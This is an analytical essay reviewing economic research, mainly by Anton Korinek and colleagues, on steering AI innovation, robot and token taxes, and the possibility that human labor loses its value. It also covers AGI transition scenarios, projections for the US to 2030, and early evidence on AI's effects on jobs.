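The 2026 version adds that as technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering first increase and then, beyond a threshold, decline. They increase at first because workers are becoming poorer, so an extra dollar helps them more. Eventually, wages are too small a part of income for raising them to help much. A 10% raise gives workers another 4% of national income when labor earns 40% of it, but only another half a percent when labor earns 5%, and the output lost through steering may be just as large as that smaller gain. Past the threshold, the best policy relies more on redistribution, and any remaining steering focuses increasingly on human well-being and less on making workers productive.

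This revises the 2019 brief, in which Korinek wrote that steering would be "even more important" when people had to compete with machines for resources. That claim now holds only up to the threshold. In *Transformative AI* (2026), the slides for a Bank of England keynote, Korinek writes that steering becomes "less powerful and less desirable" as labor's role declines. In his article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he treats steering as a way to give governments time to build institutions that don't depend on wages.

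### Should governments tax robots?

The brief ranks robot taxes below land taxes as a way to pay for compensation, but robot taxes look better as a means of steering. Korinek's keynote slides list them, with a question mark, as a way to discourage technologies that disproportionately hurt the lowest earners. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) rank robot taxes low, but this doesn't contradict the slides because the paper considers taxes only as a source of revenue.

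In their VoxEU column *Robots should be taxed, for a while*, Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles explain another advantage of a robot tax. If a government supports low-paid routine workers generously, highly paid people may cut their hours to qualify for the same support. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups, so a highly paid person would have to work longer to earn a routine worker's income. That makes cutting back less attractive, so the government can offer more generous support. The case for the tax is temporary because it depends on workers who can no longer change occupations, and they eventually retire.

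Even economists who favor a robot tax tend to recommend a low one. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best rate between 1% and 3.7%. They also show that this rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. This result resembles the Korinek–Stiglitz threshold.

Falk and Tsoukalas make a more ambitious case in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the drop in spending, since laid-off workers also buy less from its competitors. With ten equal firms, each bears a tenth of the lost demand. All ten may then automate so much that their own profits fall. In the model, only a tax on automation fully corrects this. The argument doesn't depend on any special concern for workers, but it holds only if investors and business owners don't spend enough to replace the lost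 demand. Falk and Tsoukalas also hold the rest of the economy fixed, so their ranking of policies leaves out many of the costs of a real tax.

A robot tax also requires deciding what counts as a robot. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the tokens that AI models process, on the grounds that usage is easy to audit and the risk to innovation is low. But a token tax is a blunt tool for steering innovation, because a hospital would pay the same tax on an AI system that helps its nurses as on one that replaces them.

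### Prediction, capture and foreign competition

Steering innovation depends on predicting whom it will help. Korinek concedes in *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that this is difficult, because nobody knows an invention before it exists. The failed predictions about radiologists illustrate the problem. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that the likely effects of many innovations are clear enough, and that inventors may know more than officials do. Governments could also promise to tax or reward an innovation once its effects are visible. That would help, but they would still have to work out which wage changes the innovation caused. The same difficulty made it impractical to tax the nurses' raises.

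General-purpose AI makes the problem harder. Google Maps and Waymo are separate products, but a company can use the same language model to advise its support agents or to answer customers without them. Subsidizing the development of "assistive" models may therefore do little for workers. Policy would have to target how employers use AI, whereas the brief focuses on what innovators create.

Steering also invites lobbying. Companies would insist that their products help workers, and well-organized professions would ask for protection whether or not they needed it. Broad measures such as wage subsidies or lower taxes on labor are less vulnerable to lobbying because officials don't have to judge individual inventions, but they are less precise and cost money.

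Foreign competition is a serious problem for exporters, because a factory that automates less than its rivals abroad may lose its customers. It is less of a problem in nursing, teaching or construction, where most of the work has to happen locally. A tax on using a technology also applies regardless of where the technology was invented. A large country can influence inventors elsewhere too. Dechezleprêtre and his colleagues found that after Germany's labor market reforms of the early 2000s, foreign firms more exposed to the German market reduced their automation innovation relative to others.

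### Where Acemoglu agrees and differs

Daron Acemoglu has argued for redirecting technology at least as prominently as Korinek, and the brief cites *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, his 2019 paper with Restrepo. Acemoglu and Korinek both reject the idea that technology follows a fixed path and want more research on tools that complement workers. Acemoglu describes his position as intermediate in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). He trusts private firms to experiment and doesn't ask governments to pick promising industries, but he thinks the overall direction of innovation can be systematically wrong.

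In Korinek and Stiglitz's basic model, firms choose the most productive technology, and the only problem is who gets the income. Acemoglu, by contrast, argues that firms automate too much even if one cares only about efficiency. Some machines barely outperform the workers they replace and are profitable mainly because of the tax system. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labor at 25.5% to 33.5%, compared with about 5% for equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform.

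If Acemoglu is right, some steering would raise both wages and total output, so people could support it without agreeing on how to weigh one group's welfare against another's. This makes his argument easier to accept than Korinek's for people who don't share Korinek's concern about inequality. But it applies to fewer cases, because it gives no reason to discourage a machine that is far better than the workers it replaces.

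Korinek and Acemoglu also differ about how long steering will matter. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. With effects that small, human labor stays valuable and steering can be a lasting policy. Korinek takes seriously the possibility that machines will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people, in which case steering only postpones the need for other sources of income.

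### Attempts at steering

Recent American tax policy has instead made machines cheaper relative to workers. The tax law of July 2025 permanently allows businesses to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it.

Some narrower measures resemble steering. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy but allowed therapists to use them for administrative work. The law was meant to protect patients, but it also favors AI that assists therapists over AI that replaces them. A month earlier, a group of funders including the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group announced NextLadder Ventures, which plans to spend $1 billion over 15 years, partly on AI tools for people such as social workers and public defenders. This is close to Korinek's suggestion for technology billionaires, except that few of these workers are unskilled. Both measures are too recent for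 their effects on wages to be clear.

Older evidence comes from South Korea, which reduced a tax credit for investment in automation in a reform often called the first robot tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research, cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. But the reform changed the price of buying machines, so more jobs would not show that inventors had started to design different machines.

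## What happens if human labor loses its value?

Steering can help workers only while wages make up a substantial part of income. In the last part of the brief, Korinek considers a future in which they no longer do. Economists usually ask how groups of people, such as workers and capitalists, divide scarce resources. Korinek adds artificially intelligent agents (AIAs), which include machines, algorithms and highly automated corporations. AIAs need resources such as electricity to keep running, much as people need bread. They also supply services, as workers do. If AIAs become better than people at supplying those services, AIAs and people may end up competing for the same resources.

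### Machines as competitors for resources

Korinek's main present-day example is the large technology company, which hires workers, buys raw materials and electricity, and accumulates wealth. People own these companies on paper, but he thinks they have little real control, and he writes that "ownership without control is meaningless." He mentions Mark Zuckerberg's surprise at Facebook's role in elections. The Zuckerberg example is weak, because an owner who fails to foresee what a system will do may still be able to change it. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the company's votes and announced a major change to its news feed in early 2018.

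AIAs can also use resources without taking them away from people. A bakery uses electricity, for example, but people eat the bread. Data centers may raise households' electricity bills, but as long as the data centers' services and profits go to people, some people gain what others lose. AIAs would become rivals to people in general only if they kept their earnings and spent them on more machines. Future AI systems might do that, and Korinek and Lockwood would tax computing hardware in that case. Facebook in 2019 doesn't fit this description, because its shareholders could sell their shares and spend the money.

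The brief's figure for data centers' electricity use is much too high. Korinek writes that server farms use close to 10% of the world's production "by some estimates." The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimates that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of world consumption, and expects their share to reach just under 3% in 2030. Shortly before the brief came out, Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated about 1% for 2018. Korinek may have used a figure for all information technology, including networks and people's own devices, which some estimates put near 10%.

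Korinek and McKelvey (2026) later tried to measure the AI economy directly in *Measuring the AI Economy*, by drawing a boundary around all AI-related activity in the United States. Korinek explains in his keynote slides that everything AI produces falls inside the boundary, while chips and energy count as imports from the "human" economy. According to the paper, spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, computing capacity by over 200%, and quality-adjusted output by over 2,000%. Output therefore grew at least 21-fold each year, with roughly a threefold increase from added capacity and the remaining sevenfold from better algorithms.

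The 2,000% figure mostly reflects how quickly AI is getting cheaper. If the price of an answer falls by 90% and people ask ten times as many questions, measured output grows tenfold while spending stays the same, and the extra answers are probably worth less than the early ones. Spending is a better measure of the resources AI takes from the rest of the economy. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports Korinek and McKelvey's total as roughly $250 billion a year, less than 1% of US output.

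### Income and meaning without work

Korinek thinks human labor "may well become irrelevant" in the labor market in coming decades. People would then need another source of income, such as a social dividend or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Free healthcare and education would make cash payments smaller and easier to defend politically. He adds that some people may want to subsidize work that gives workers a sense of meaning, even if it is economically wasteful.

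The alternative Korinek gives is to let "Malthusian forces play out." The economist Thomas Malthus argued that population grows or shrinks until incomes just cover the cost of staying alive. If wages fell below that cost and nobody provided other income, people without savings would die even as the economy grew richer.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, define the condition more exactly. Labor becomes economically redundant when a machine that can do a person's work costs less than the person needs to live. Machines may be able to do everything long before that, but at too high a price. If the price halves every two years, the wait is

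years until redundancy = 2 × log₂(cost of the machine ÷ cost of subsistence)

If the cost of a machine halves every two years, one that costs $1 billion to do work a person does for $1,000 would match the person's cost in about 40 years. That halving time comes from computer chips, however. A robot that bathes patients also needs motors and batteries, which get cheaper more slowly.

Korinek and Juelfs respond to the common objection that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines are better at everything, by arguing that such work may not pay enough to live on. They take more seriously what they call nostalgic jobs, such as priest or judge, which people may want other people to do. These jobs can keep wages up if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person, and have enough income to pay.

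Korinek and Juelfs then argue that the first people to stop working should be those who produce little and dislike their jobs. Welfare systems that make low earners work for their benefits do the opposite. They also argue that people who love their work should continue even if they no longer produce anything useful.

Korinek and Juelfs partly revise the brief. They would subsidize work only if it benefits other people, for example by keeping society stable, or if workers underestimate how much it benefits them. Otherwise they prefer an unconditional basic income once labor is redundant. They don't recommend one before then, because paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue when they wrote.

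Korinek argues that people could live well without jobs, pointing out that although unemployment makes people miserable, retirement on average makes them happier. The comparison is encouraging, but retirees usually have savings, friends at the same stage of life and decades of work to look back on, all of which a 25-year-old who never finds a job would lack.

### The race between automation and investment

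Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how wages could get that low in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do. In their model, production requires many tasks that complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Machines can do the simpler tasks, but only people can do the rest.

The table applies their formulas to made-up numbers. A machine does as much as one worker in any task it can do, and its owner earns the return.

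| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Return per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 4.0 | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 8 | 8.3 | 2.78 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 8 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, workers are scarce and earn about seven times as much as a machine. When machines become able to do another fifth of all tasks, workers crowd into half as many tasks as before. Output rises by a quarter, but the wage falls by more than 60%. Doubling the number of machines then raises the wage above its starting point, because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck again. In the last row, no such tasks are left, so a worker is worth exactly as much as one more machine and further investment can't raise the wage.

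Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, and on whether any human tasks remain. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. The frontier of what machines can do advances steadily, so the distribution of tasks along this scale determines how quickly people run out of work. Four distributions give four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** There are always harder tasks left, and machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise at a similar pace.
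- **Baseline AGI:** Human tasks have a maximum difficulty, which machines reach after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before that date. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- **Aggressive AGI:** Machines reach the maximum after five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- **Bout of automation:** Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine as investment catches up.

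Nobody knows which distribution of task complexity is right. Korinek and Suh defend a maximum by arguing that the human brain has finite computing power. That is a reasonable argument about what machines could do, but laws and customs could still reserve some tasks for people. The model also assumes a single representative household that owns all the machines, so a wage collapse makes nobody in it poor, whereas in reality many people own almost no capital.

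Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse, as land does in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. If a tenth of income goes to minerals, for example, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and labor loses its scarcity after 25, because the shortage limits investment while automation continues. This is a more convincing version of the brief's claim that people and machines may compete for resources, because it doesn't require machines to escape their owners' control.

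### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, applies a similar model to the United States up to 2030. It does not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, how much cheaper it makes them, how often it replaces the worker, and how many new tasks for humans appear. About 62% of workers are in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI doesn't directly affect the work of the rest.

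The gain in productivity is roughly the labor share multiplied by the first three of these assumptions. In the substantial scenario, that gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3%. GDP rises by more because higher returns also attract investment.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
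| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
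| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Wages outside cognitive work rise because, for example, cheap designs and permits lead to more construction projects, and builders become scarce. Laid-off office workers can't easily take these jobs. Even in normal times, only about one in seven people who find a job moves between cognitive and other work, and switching is much harder in the extreme scenario.

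The faster pay adjusts, the less of the damage takes the form of unemployment. If cognitive wages could fall immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

The model's most important omission is robotics. It assumes AI can't do physical work, which is why builders and care workers do so well in the extreme scenario and largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. More than a third of workers therefore always have jobs that AI can't do, so the model can't show human labor losing all its value. It also leaves out government policy, recessions, financial crises and the drop in spending when people lose their jobs. Finally, it assumes that displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn its full wage, which is unrealistic for a manager who retrains as an electrician.

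According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, economists who read a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what the data already show. Several also doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### Can labor income hold up while its share falls?

Workers' total income barely changes in the extreme scenario. If GDP without AI is 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. With AI, GDP is 132 and workers receive 45% of it, which is still about 60. Capital income rises to about 72, so owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain.

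Total pay stays steady, but the total for cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and other workers gain nearly the amount lost. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the cognitive workers' loss and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. They add that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

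In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) infers that a falling labor share may require much less redistribution than people assume. He extended the scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a group would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario, where growth is too small to offset their smaller share. He also thinks adjustment will be easier than the paper suggests. Accountants can retire while young people train as nurses, so the workforce can change without every accountant having to switch occupations. Governments could also help workers by shifting taxes from wages to consumption, and they have paid out large sums quickly before. In 2020, US unemployment benefits were worth about 2.5% of GDP.

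Tabarrok's main point holds, but his tax proposal probably helps less than he estimates. He calculates that with a labor share of 45%, each dollar moved from wage taxes to consumption taxes saves workers 55 cents, which assumes that they do 45% of the consuming. Their share is probably higher, because owners of capital tend to consume less of their income. If workers did 60% of the consuming, the change would save them only 40 cents. Retirement and new entrants also do little for a 45-year-old accountant, and Tabarrok concedes that they don't contribute much by 2030.

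A less impressive technology could hurt workers more. In one variant, AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers in 90% of its uses and creates no new tasks, while investment responds slowly. GDP rises by 7.2%, but total labor income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up between 9% below and 30% above its level without AI, depending on how readily investment expands.

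As labor's share of GDP approaches zero, the economy also has to grow much more to keep workers' income from falling. If workers start with 60% of GDP, GDP has to double to maintain their income when their share falls to 30%, and grow twelvefold when it falls to 5%. In the future the brief describes, workers would need income from something other than wages, however rich the economy became.

### Why labor may keep its value

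David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, thinks AI could make ordinary workers more valuable. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argues that aging rich countries are more likely to run short of workers than of jobs, and that AI could help people with moderate training do work that now requires an expert. His example is the nurse practitioner, who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, which used to be done by doctors.

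Autor and Neil Thompson add in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect on pay depends on which part of a job machines take over. If machines do the simple parts, the remaining work requires more skill and pays better, but if they do the skilled parts, more people can do the job and its pay falls. On this view, the main danger is that hard-won skills lose their value, and governments should worry more about the quality of jobs than about replacing wages altogether.

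History supports Autor, and Korinek and Juelfs themselves cite his finding that 63.5% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs only recombine old basic tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. A machine that could do all the basic tasks could do any new job as soon as that job appeared. Past automation can't settle this central disagreement, because every earlier machine left some basic tasks to people.

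In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, and her coauthors measured how quickly the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the trend had started before ChatGPT. The share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had stayed about the same, but it should have fallen if AI were already replacing people on a large scale. These results are what one would expect if AI takes decades to transform work, as computers did in offices.

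### The evidence on jobs so far

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average and had practically no effect on earnings or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

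The clearest sign of harm is still the relative drop in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but the decline began when few companies were using AI much, so AI may not explain all of it. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but did find tentative evidence that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. These results are consistent with companies adjusting by leaving entry-level positions unfilled, which would have little effect on the overall unemployment rate.

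Goldschlag (2026) argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that researchers need much more complete data on which firms and workers use AI and for what. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. They assume that by mid-2026 people used it for only about a tenth of the work it could affect.

The evidence rules out mass displacement so far, but it fits all three scenarios for 2030, which barely diverge before 2028. Between mid-2026 and 2030, cognitive employment falls by 0.5% in the modest scenario, 3.9% in the substantial one and 21.5% in the extreme one. The occupational mix that Gimbel tracks should eventually help to show which scenario is unfolding.
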